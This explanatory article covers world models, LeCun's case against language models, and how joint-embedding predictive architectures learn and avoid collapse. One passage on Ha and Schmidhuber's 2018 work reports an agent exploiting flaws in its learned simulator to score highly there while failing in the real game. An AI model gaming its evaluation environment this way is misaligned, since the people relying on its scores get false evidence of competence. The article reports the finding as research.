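# World models as a proposed successor to language models

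## What world models are and what they are meant to replace

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. A robot with a good world model could predict, before touching a cup on a table, where a push of a certain strength and direction would move it. Yann LeCun, who helped lay the groundwork for modern neural networks, argues that systems of this kind will replace language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

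### Predicting words and predicting the cup

A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next token of text, which is a word or a piece of one. During training, the network receives a passage such as "she pushed the cup too hard and it slid off the" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the actual next token, such as "table", would get a slightly higher probability. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of how people reason in writing. To write, it predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

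Today's leading models go well beyond this recipe. They take images as well as text, and Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) points out that they also rely on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), multi-step reasoning and outside tools. "Next-word predictor" fairly describes the first stage of their training but understates what they can now do.

Next-token prediction is a form of self-supervised learning, in which the training data already contain the answers. Nobody has to label the sentence about the cup, because the next word is in the text. The same method works on video. If a camera films a hand pushing cups around for a week, the training program can show a network the first half-second of each push and use the rest of the clip as the answer. If a robot does the pushing, its log of motor commands also records which action led to which result, information that ordinary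 video lacks.

Raw video is hard to predict because a single frame can hold a million pixels, most of which have nothing to do with the cup. Many world models therefore work on embeddings instead. An embedding, also called a latent representation, is the list of numbers a network uses to represent an input, and the part of the network that computes it is called the encoder. A good encoder produces similar lists for two photographs of a cup near the table's edge, even if the lighting differs, and a noticeably different list for a photograph of the cup in the middle of the table. The cup's distance from the edge can be represented by the list as a whole rather than by any single number.

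A world model for the cup takes the embedding of the present scene and a proposed push, and outputs the embedding of the scene after the push. *DreamTest* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, similarly defines a world model as one that learns how an environment evolves in response to an agent's actions. Researchers call a model that takes an action as input "action-conditioned". In *K-PWM* (2026), a paper on world models for control, a robot with such a model forms an internal representation of its surroundings, predicts how they may evolve under each candidate action, and picks an action that serves its objective before it moves. With the cup, the robot would try a soft push, a hard push and a push to the left inside the model, and reject the hard push because the model predicts that the cup would end up on the floor.

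Not everyone uses the term this way. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats the definition as unsettled and divides the field into internal representations of the world and predictions of its future. The first category is broad enough to include what a language model has learned about cups from text, which lets it answer correctly, in words, when asked what happens to a cup pushed off a table. In the second category, generative world models produce the future observation itself, such as video frames of the sliding cup, while other designs predict only its embedding. In Tech Brew's *Why is everyone in AI talking about world models?*, Ranjay Krishna, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, offered several interpretations of the term. The simplest was about predicting what would happen if you pushed something, which LeCun's proposal needs a model to do.

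### Where the idea comes from

The idea has several roots, some of them in engineering. *Business World Model* (2026) traces one to the title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Control engineers later built this principle into model-predictive control, in which a controller simulates many action sequences, executes the first step of the best one, and then plans again from the resulting state.

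The term was already in use in AI by then. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a planning program for a robot that searched a space of "world models" for one in which its goal held true. Each world model was a list of logical statements describing a single state of a room. The program predicted the effects of actions using operators such as push(u, x, y), which stands for the robot pushing object u from place x to place y. Applying an operator deleted the statements that no longer held and added the new ones, so a cup pushed from x to y always arrived at y. The program learned none of this from experience, and it could not represent a cup tipping over or sliding too far unless a programmer had written in that possibility.

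World models that learn date from about 1990. In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one time step to the next, to model an environment, and then using that model to plan. Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, had a network learn a world model by interacting with an unknown environment, then improved each plan by running it through a chain of copies of that model. They tried the method on a robotics task and on balancing a pole.

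The revival came in 2018, and Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'*, traces many of today's efforts to it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an agent with three parts to play simple video games. An encoder compressed each frame of a car-racing game into an embedding of 32 numbers. A recurrent network learned to predict the next embedding from the current one, the action and its own memory, written as $P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$, where $z$ is the embedding, $a$ the action and $h$ the memory. A controller then chose the steering, accelerator and brake. The encoder and predictor formed the world model and contained nearly all of the agent's complexity, with about 4.8 million parameters compared with the controller's 867. Both learned from 10,000 runs of random play, without seeing the score.

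With only the encoder's output, the controller averaged 632 points and wobbled off sharp corners. When it could also read the predictor's memory, it averaged 906, just over the 900 that counts as solving the game. In a second game, in which the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the world model's simulation, which they called a dream, and then put it into the real game. There it survived about 1,100 time steps on average, more than the 750 needed.

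The controller sometimes learned to exploit flaws in the simulation, a problem that matters for any plan to let a machine act on its own predictions. In some early runs, it found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting at all, but this did not work in the actual game. When the researchers turned the simulation's randomness down to its lowest setting, the controller scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 in the simulation but 193 in the actual game, slightly below the 210 of a player pressing buttons at random. They got the good result by adding randomness, which made the flaws harder to exploit. A robot with the same weakness might choose a push because its model wrongly predicts that the cup will stop at the edge.

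*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the 2018 paper as an open homage to Schmidhuber's 1990 work, with a modern toolkit as the new part. That seems about right, since the idea of learning a model and planning with it had been around for decades before anyone could make it work from raw pixels.

### LeCun's proposal

LeCun became known for his work on convolutional neural networks, which transformed image recognition, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He was chief AI scientist at Meta until 2025, when he left to found AMI Labs, a company that builds world models. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) summarizes his complaint that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions.

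LeCun set out his alternative in a June 2022 position paper. In its abstract, which Benzon reproduced in *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he asks how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals, and how they could plan over several time horizons at once. He proposes an agent with a predictive world model at its centre, drives of its own, and a stack of "joint embedding" networks that learn by self-supervision. Its building block, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts the embedding of a missing or future input rather than the input itself. Unlike the racing-game encoder, a JEPA doesn't have to learn embeddings from which another network could redraw the frame, so it can track the cup without reproducing the grain of the table.

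### What "successor" could mean

According to Tech Brew, LeCun told a symposium at MIT around the time he was preparing to leave Meta that world models would be the dominant AI architecture within three to five years, and that by then "nobody in their right mind" would use language models of today's type. But people can mean quite different things by a successor to language models, and a success by one standard may count for little by another.

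The most modest version of the claim is that world models would become the better way to control robots, cars and factory equipment, while language models would keep the office work. A robot arm that can push an unfamiliar cup to a marked spot on a wet table, without hours of practice on that cup, would be evidence for this. The industrial AI that LeCun promoted in Seoul in October 2026 fits this version, as do his favourite examples of what is missing: robots that match a ten-year-old, and cars that learn to drive in a few hours of practice, as a teenager can. Success would have enormous commercial value, but it would not settle whether world models should replace language models for work such as drafting contracts.

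A stronger version makes the world model the core of a general system and keeps a language model as its interface. If someone types "move the cup away from the laptop", the language model turns the sentence into a goal, the world model works out which pushes would reach it, and the language model reports back in words. The language model would no longer choose the plan. Infobae suggests that the approaches may prove complementary, which fits this arrangement but also the reverse, where a language model chooses the plan and uses a world model as one tool among many. The two arrangements could look nearly identical from outside, but they can be distinguished by which component chooses the plan when their predictions about the cup differ.

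Full replacement is the most demanding version of the claim, because the new systems would have to do everything language models now do, and do it better, including writing, translating, programming, proving theorems and answering questions in fluent prose. LeCun grants that next-word prediction excels at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, so the new systems would have to outperform language models even there. In his remark at MIT, he did not say outright which version he meant. Read literally, the remark comes closest to full replacement, but the phrase "of the type that we have today" is compatible with keeping a language model as an interface.

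### Three paths

If the approach works in at least one of these senses, the change could come about in three different ways.

In a gradual climb, the new approach improves visibly for years before it matches language models. For example, an early prototype would slide one kind of cup across one table, a later one would handle cups it had never seen, and a third would clear the table and load the dishwasher. Published scores would rise from release to release, while language models stayed ahead on most general measures. Customers would probably start using the new systems early in the narrow areas where they were already good enough, and anyone who plotted the results could roughly estimate when the new systems would match language models.

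In a sudden overtaking, world models would go from clearly behind language models to clearly ahead within months. For years before that, observers would see only interesting papers and small demonstrations with cups and blocks, and no sign of a threat to the leading language models. Then one system, or a few in quick succession, would pass those models on the measures people already use to compare AI systems, much sooner than the trend in earlier results had suggested. The lead would have to be clear across everything the claim of succession covers, so full replacement would require a lead in programming and prose as well as in physical tasks. A spectacular robot video or a record on one benchmark that suits world models would not be enough.

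Absorption would be the hardest outcome to spot, because language-model companies would adopt the new methods and no separate successor would appear. Familiar products would get better at physical prediction, so a chatbot that used to misjudge where the pushed cup would land might start getting it right. The evidence would be in technical reports, in which the companies described training their models to predict embeddings or adding a learned simulator for planning. LeCun's ideas could succeed while the companies he criticises kept their customers.

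Different areas could also take different paths. World models might gradually gain ground in robotics while language-model companies absorbed the same techniques for everything else, so watching only robots or only chatbots would give an incomplete picture. The paths are also hard to tell apart early on, because a small prototype that trails far behind the leading language models would be expected whether the approach was going to improve gradually, overtake them suddenly, or never work.

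## LeCun's case against language models

Language models need a successor only if they will stall short of human-level intelligence, and LeCun thinks they will. In March 2026 he granted that they were becoming very good at writing code and would help wherever code could help, but said "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (The News International, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). His reasons concern the data these models learn from, the way errors build up over a long answer, and their grasp of the physical world.

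### The data argument

LeCun often makes the first point with a sum, which he repeated in an interview clip that IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported on 30 November 2026. A typical language model, he said, trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and 20 to 30 trillion come close to all the text on the public internet. At three bytes per token, that makes

$$(20 \text{ to } 30) \times 10^{12} \times 3 \text{ bytes} = 60 \text{ to } 90 \text{ TB}.$$

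A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun puts the flow of information through the optic nerve at about 2 MB a second, so the total from sight alone is

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \text{ MB/s} \approx 115 \text{ TB}.$$

LeCun rounds both results to 100 TB. A small child has therefore taken in at least as many bytes through sight as the largest models take in through text, and the child knows that a cup slides when pushed and falls off the edge of a table. He believes that text captures only a narrow, abstract part of what people know, and that training on text alone will therefore never produce human-level AI.

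The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of learning. By this count, a child who stares at a blank wall for one minute takes in 120 MB, as much as 400 novels of 100,000 words each at three bytes a word, though nearly all of it repeats the first glance. In Paris in July 2026, LeCun went further and argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. That may be true, but the byte count can't establish it, because it measures what reaches the brain and not what the child retains.

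Redundancy in video is partly useful, because a network that learns by predicting video depends on regularities between frames, and film of hands and cups has many of them. Blind children are a harder problem for the argument, since they learn to reason, plan and find their way around a kitchen without any of the 115 TB of visual data. They can still hear, touch and act on things and feel the results, so their case is evidence against the importance of visual data in particular. It leaves open whether a mind needs some kind of contact with the world.

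LeCun's conclusion also applies only to training on text alone, and the leading models already learn from images too. For a technology company, 115 TB is not much data. It fits on a handful of big hard disks, so a laboratory that thought its models were held back by the amount of data could add that much. The real dispute is whether today's training methods can produce physical understanding from video, and the calculation is irrelevant to that question.

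A better version of the argument is about efficiency. A child who heard two words a second through every waking moment of those four years would hear about 115 million words, roughly 170,000 times fewer than the model's 20 trillion tokens, yet four-year-olds speak fluently. Children learn far more efficiently, and the reason could be sight, touch, the freedom to act, or evolved brain structure, but the comparison can't separate these. Language models are inefficient by this standard, but they can still learn a great deal if given enough data.

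### Compounding error

The second argument is mathematical. LeCun presented it at a debate at New York University in March 2023, with the slogan that autoregressive language models, meaning those that base each new token on the ones they have already written, "are doomed". A Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, preserves the thread in which he spelled the argument out. Let $e$ be the probability that any given token leaves the set of correct answers. Then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

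$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens, which is a page or two, is right about 0.004% of the time. LeCun wrote that training can make $e$ smaller but can't eliminate the problem, so a solution would require models that are fluent without being autoregressive. He was still using the slogan at another New York University talk in September 2025, according to PPC Land.

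Nobody seriously disputes the algebra, but it depends on assumptions that Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no later token can repair an earlier mistake. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

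The assumption that errors are never repaired probably matters most. Miranda instead considers a model that can go off track and recover. If it slips with probability $e$ at each step and recovers with probability $r$, its chance of being on track approaches $r/(r+e)$ as the answer gets longer. With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, that limit is about 91%, whereas LeCun's formula goes to zero. Miranda proposes to test which formula fits language models that work with a verifier (a program that checks each step, such as a proof checker), but has no results yet.

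Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the equal error rates instead. They argue that only 5 to 10% of tokens, such as a factual claim or a logical "not", really depend on distant context. Grammar and the surrounding text largely settle the rest, whose error rate therefore approaches zero. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, they write

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \, (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

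If 90 of an answer's 1,000 tokens are key tokens with a 1% error rate and the rest are always right, the answer is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had that error rate. Accuracy still declines exponentially with length if key tokens remain 9% of the text. To avoid this, the number of key tokens must grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that it does, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark.

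Language models' errors aren't independent, but that alone doesn't answer LeCun's argument, because one error can make the next more likely. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), models worked through long, repetitive tasks in which every step had one right answer. Their accuracy was almost perfect up to a certain task length, then fell to zero faster than exponentially.

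*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that helps explain such a drop. The researchers gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time, yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then changed how many mistakes appeared in the record of the model's earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too.

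The evidence so far favours LeCun, and if anything his formula looks too generous. But the effect vanished in Qwen3's "thinking" models, which reinforcement learning had trained to write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Written reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in one go. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 670 billion parameters, couldn't reliably add more than six without it. Using written reasoning, GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, that would mean about one error per 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues caution that the task is artificial, and that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

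LeCun's algebra also has an optimistic consequence, which Sinha and colleagues draw out. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the task length at which it succeeds half the time is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

At 99% accuracy per step, $H$ is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would barely show up on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

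The real tasks that models can complete have lengthened in roughly this way. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 it found that this length was doubling about every seven months. After revising its set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data as of October 2026, gives about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

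The same data provide a rough test of whether a model runs a fixed risk of fatal error per unit of work. If it did, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Opus 4.6 that would be almost four hours, but METR's estimate is 70 minutes. So the model fails more often on fairly short tasks than a fixed risk would imply, and less often on very long ones. This suggests that some tasks are simply hard for the model, rather than that every extra step carries the same risk. The evidence is weak, though, because METR's tasks differ in much more than length, and the 50% and 80% estimates come from one fitted curve with wide error bars. Anyone who wants even 80% reliability can hand over only about an hour's work at a time.

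The argument is strongest where mistakes cannot be undone. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) contains a newer theory of how long outputs degrade, but it too assumes that later tokens never undo an error. That assumption fails for a coding agent, which routinely runs its program, sees a test fail and fixes the bug, whereas a robot that knocks over a cup and breaks it cannot reverse the mistake. Compounding error is therefore a more serious concern for physical action than for the text LeCun had in mind. It also applies to world models used for physical action, because their predictions become less accurate further into the future.

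### Planning in unfamiliar games

LeCun's third argument is that language models neither plan nor understand the physical world. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world hard, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). These are separate claims, and the performance of language models rebuts the one about planning much more convincingly than the one about the physical world.

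The most relevant test of planning is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence. The player gets no instructions and has to explore to learn how the game responds to each action and what counts as winning, then find a way to win. People can solve every game. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

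The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Under the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Under the standard harness, more reasoning effort raised the score from 38.6% at the medium setting to 62.7% at the maximum. Preserving the earlier reasoning helped far more, raising the score to 98.4% even at medium effort.

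OpenAI had noticed the same thing in July with an older model. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard score is better for comparing models with each other, because they all play under the same conditions. The higher score seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, since people don't forget their thinking after each move.

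It's hard to argue that these systems can't plan. ARC Prize found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, invented its own shorthand for the state of play, and planned with both. Together these are a world model in a fairly literal sense, although one written in symbols, much like the 1970 robot planner's. Astra also had to discover the rules for itself.

GPT-6 Astra's network does a good deal of multi-step work internally, so its planning isn't only in its written notes, though written reasoning clearly extends what it can do. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that when Astra can't write any reasoning before it answers, it still succeeds half the time on tasks that take people somewhere between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra scored close to the top of the test. From data up to April 2026, the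 experimenters had expected models to pass seven minutes only around 2028.

LeCun can reasonably answer that ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based and abstract, with an exact rule for what each action does. They are more like language and chess than like pushing a cup across a wet table, where it may slide, stick or tip over depending on things no camera can see. A model could be excellent at these games and still be hopeless at predicting what the cup will do.

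### Robots, proofs and programs

Robot control is a more direct test. RoboDojo measures how well an AI system operates a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on it, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of a video in which the model directs physical robots as they solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture.

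The company reported these figures for its own product, most of them come from a simulator, and a score of 64.9% leaves a lot of room for improvement. Even so, a general-purpose model that beats most purpose-built controllers is hard to reconcile with the view that language models have no useful grasp of physical cause and effect. Factory results also count against that view. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with 96% success. But sorting parts is a narrow task in an orderly setting, and at that rate one attempt in 25 still fails.

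None of these tests measures how much practice a model needs, and LeCun is impressed by how little a teenager needs. Fable 5.2 reportedly handles robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on, which is relevant evidence, but it was first trained on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Giving a model and a person the same few hours with an unfamiliar machine would be much more informative than another score on a fixed set of tasks.

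LeCun's concession on mathematics and programming rests on their being predictable, but recent results challenge that description. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that any network in which no single link holds two parts together can be covered by closed loops so that each link belongs to exactly two of them. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, one of them largely on its own. If these claims hold up, the models wrote arguments that specialists had looked for and not found, so the steps can't have been predictable in any ordinary sense.

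In a similar case from software, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself and other agents for eight days as they wrote, tested and reviewed code. Anthropic says the system starts up on a laptop and has its own core, drivers, file storage and login screen. Under LeCun's formula, a project this long should be impossible if errors occur at any plausible fixed rate and are never repaired.

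A more plausible reason why language models do so well here is that their work is easy to check. A compiler or a proof checker can detect a failed step within seconds, which gives a model many chances to recover. Results are weaker where no such exact check is available. On AutomationBench, a test of ordinary business workflows, the best score in November was Gemini 4 Carbon's 53.9%, while the best on the programming test FrontierSWE v2 was Fable 5.2's 69.9%. The two tests may differ in difficulty for other reasons, so the comparison is only suggestive. If it holds, the dividing line is whether a task can be checked quickly, which would put much office work in the same group as robotics.

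### How LeCun's predictions have fared

LeCun's clearest wrong prediction came in January 2022, when he told Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves along when someone pushes the table. He said even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. Language models soon answered questions of this kind correctly. Many sentences about tables, trays and spilled coffee implied the fact, so no text had to state it outright.

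LeCun's 2023 prediction failed in its most practical part, which was that fixing the errors would require models to stop generating text one token at a time. He was right that errors lead to more errors, as the experiment with the running total confirmed. But Sinha and colleagues' thinking models still generate text one token at a time. They differ from earlier models because reinforcement learning rewarded them for reaching the right answer, and they had room to reason before committing to one.

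LeCun has also said that language models can't be made factual or controllable. Taken literally, the claim about factuality has not been refuted, since nobody has built a language model that never states a falsehood. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, such errors persist partly because a model that lacks a fact tends to be wrong in the same way every time, so asking it repeatedly and taking the majority answer doesn't help. The prediction looks much weaker if it means that models can't become reliable enough for serious work, but LeCun never gave an error rate that would settle it.

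LeCun's complaint about memory is partly right. According to The News International, he argues that language models work within a fixed window of text and learn nothing lasting from new experience. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 supports him, because it shows how much worse a system performs when it can't keep its past reasoning. But engineers fixed this problem with software around the model, without needing a new architecture, at least for games that last a few hundred moves. It is still unknown whether the same approach would work for a robot that has to remember a house for years.

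His claims about driving and learning speed still hold. No car on sale has reached level 5, the ability to drive anywhere without a human, and no language model has learned a physical skill with as little practice as a teenager needs. In Seoul he also said that no robot could yet do a task it hadn't been trained for. That claim seemed well supported in October 2026, but less so in November, when Anthropic described Fable 5.2's work with robots. An independent laboratory would need to repeat Anthropic's result before it could count as a refutation.

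LeCun's largest claim, that language models are a dead end for superintelligence, can't be tested yet. He made it to the Financial Times in January 2026, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026). An approach can improve rapidly before it stalls, so good results don't refute him, and he hasn't named a result that would. The companies also keep changing what they build. If a future Claude or GPT learns from video and robot logs as well as text, keeps a lasting memory and reaches human level, its makers could say that LeCun had been wrong, and he could reply that it was no longer a language model.

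## How a joint-embedding predictive architecture learns

A JEPA, the building block of LeCun's alternative, learns to compute embeddings while learning to predict them. It can therefore leave out of its embeddings whatever it can't predict, but nothing in the basic objective stops it from leaving out everything.

### One training step

Suppose a robot's log holds a picture of a cup before a push, the motor command for the push, and a picture of the cup afterwards. Call them the context $x$, the action $a$ and the target $y$. The encoder $E$ turns the first picture into an embedding, $E(x)$. A second network, the predictor $P$, takes $E(x)$ and the action and outputs a guess at the embedding of the second picture. The encoder then processes the second picture as well, and the training program computes the squared distance between the guess and the result:

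$$L = \|P(E(x), a) - E(y)\|^2.$$

If embeddings had only two numbers, and the predictor guessed (0.6, 0.5) when the second picture's embedding was (0.7, 0.4), the loss would be $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. The program adjusts both networks slightly to lower the loss, then moves on to the next push. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss, plus a term to discourage collapse, for a simulated robot that rearranges blocks. Photographs and ordinary video have no motor commands, so for these the predictor receives the position of the hidden region instead of $a$.

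*The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) explains that this should teach the encoder because the predictor can succeed only if $E(x)$ contains enough information to determine $E(y)$. For the predictor to infer the embedding of a car's wheels from a view of its hood, the hood's embedding must represent that the object is a car. For it to predict where a push will leave the cup, $E(x)$ must represent where the cup is now.

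### Leaving out the leaves

Suppose the scene also includes a window behind the table, with a tree moving in the wind. The push largely determines the cup's next position, $c$, but nothing in the picture determines the next arrangement of the leaves, $\ell$. A model that predicts pixels has to predict both, and under squared error its best guess for the leaves is a blurred average of their possible arrangements. Its remaining error is the variance of the leaves, which training cannot remove.

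A JEPA can change the target as well as the guess. Let the embedding of the second picture be $(v c, w \ell)$, where $v$ and $w$ are the weights the encoder gives to the cup and the leaves. The lowest loss the predictor can reach is then

$$L_{\min} = v^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(c \mid x, a) + w^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(\ell \mid x, a).$$

Setting $w$ to zero removes both the leaves and their error. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the precise location of each leaf on a tree as an example of detail that generative objectives emphasise and its own objective ignores. Its objective keeps information such as the path of a moving object.

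But this sorts details by how predictable they are, and some unpredictable details matter a great deal. For example, a child's hand may reach into the picture and grab the cup. A hairline crack in the cup poses a different problem. It is visible beforehand and would help predict whether the cup breaks, but training encourages the encoder to keep it only if the videos show cracked cups breaking, and only very weakly if that happens once in a million clips. A planner that relies on the encoder's embeddings can't recover details the encoder drops. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that the information in the embedding limits what their world model can do.

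A planner also needs to know about some kinds of uncertainty. If a cup might tip left or right, a model trained with squared error to make a single prediction will predict something in between, which never happens. LeCun's design includes an optional extra input, usually written $z$, that selects one of the possible futures. V-JEPA, the video model described below, makes one deterministic prediction. *VJEPA* (2026), which describes a different model despite the similar name, points this out and proposes predicting a probability distribution over future embeddings. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) later tries to represent uncertainty as well.

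### Collapse

In the formula above, shrinking $v$ lowers the loss too, because even the cup isn't perfectly predictable. Taken to the limit, this gives an encoder that outputs the same list of numbers, $k$, for every picture:

$$E(x) = k \text{ for every } x, \qquad P(k, a) = k \text{ for every } a,$$
$$L = \|k - k\|^2 = 0.$$

If the encoder gives every input the same embedding, the predictions are perfect, but the embedding of a cup on the table is identical to that of a cup on the floor. Researchers call this collapse. Models that reconstruct pixels or learn from human labels avoid it, because a constant embedding can't reproduce different images or match different labels. A JEPA has neither safeguard. Because it doesn't have to reconstruct pixels, it can ignore details such as the leaves, but it can also collapse.

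Collapse can also be partial. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse from dimensional collapse, in which embeddings still differ but occupy only a few of their dimensions. This would happen, for example, if all 1,000 numbers in an embedding rose and fell together from one input to the next.

An encoder trained on video could also fail in a subtler way, by giving each clip a unique embedding, like a serial number, and repeating it for every frame. Predicting the next frame's embedding would then be trivial, but the embeddings would contain no information about the cup's motion. *MotionJEPA* (2026) calls this temporal feature collapse and aims to prevent it by capturing visual changes in the embedding.

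### A target that moves slowly

The oldest of the remedies discussed here uses two copies of the encoder. The first, with internal numbers $\theta$, processes the context and learns in the usual way. The second, with internal numbers $\bar\theta$, processes the target and follows the first slowly:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\bar\theta + (1-m)\theta.$$

With $m = 0.99$, each step moves the second copy 1% of the way towards the first. The training program also stops the gradient at the target. Within each step, it treats $E_{\bar\theta}(y)$ as fixed and adjusts only the context encoder and the predictor to bring the prediction closer to it.

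A constant encoder still has zero loss under this scheme. When the method works, it is because training starts from a network whose outputs differ between pictures and never reaches the constant solution. Balestriero and LeCun note that if researchers remove the slow copy and the predictor from earlier image models, the encoder collapses and its embeddings classify pictures no better than chance. They also complain that the loss becomes a poor measure of progress. It may not fall steadily during training, so engineers have to check the embeddings against labelled pictures, which self-supervised learning was meant to make unnecessary.

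### Penalties on the embeddings

The alternative is to penalize collapse. VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun published in 2021, adds two penalties computed over a batch of examples. The first applies when a number in the embedding varies too little from example to example, which rules out an encoder that gives every input the same embedding. The second applies when two numbers vary together, which rules out an embedding whose 1,000 numbers all rise and fall together.

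These penalties can still miss a degenerate embedding. For example, an embedding could be $(g, g)$ or $(g, -g)$ with equal chance, where $g$ is a number drawn from a bell curve. Both numbers vary as much as they should and their covariance is zero, so VICReg does not penalise the embedding. But the points form an X, and the first number determines the second except for its sign. Balestriero and LeCun use this X as a test case. They also prove that two distributions can share any finite number of moments, such as averages, variances and covariances, and still differ.

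Their own remedy is SIGReg (Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization), which pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same bell-curve spread in every direction. Testing the shape of a cloud directly in 1,000 dimensions takes a lot of computation, so SIGReg tests it in one dimension at a time. It picks a random direction $u$ and projects the embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_N$ of a batch onto it, which gives one number per example. It then measures how far those numbers depart from a standard bell curve, and repeats this for many directions. The X-shaped cloud fails this test when projected onto one of its diagonals, because half of the points land on exactly zero.

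The measure of departure is the Epps–Pulley test, a statistical test from 1983. It compares characteristic functions, which identify a distribution uniquely, as a fingerprint identifies a person:

$$T(u) = N\int \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{i t\, u \cdot z_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 w(t)\, dt,$$

where $w(t)$ is a weight that favours small values of $t$. For a constant encoder, the first term has absolute value 1 at every $t$. The bell curve's term is 0.61 at $t = 1$ and 0.14 at $t = 2$. The gap makes $T(u)$ positive in every direction, so the constant encoder pays a penalty however well it predicts.

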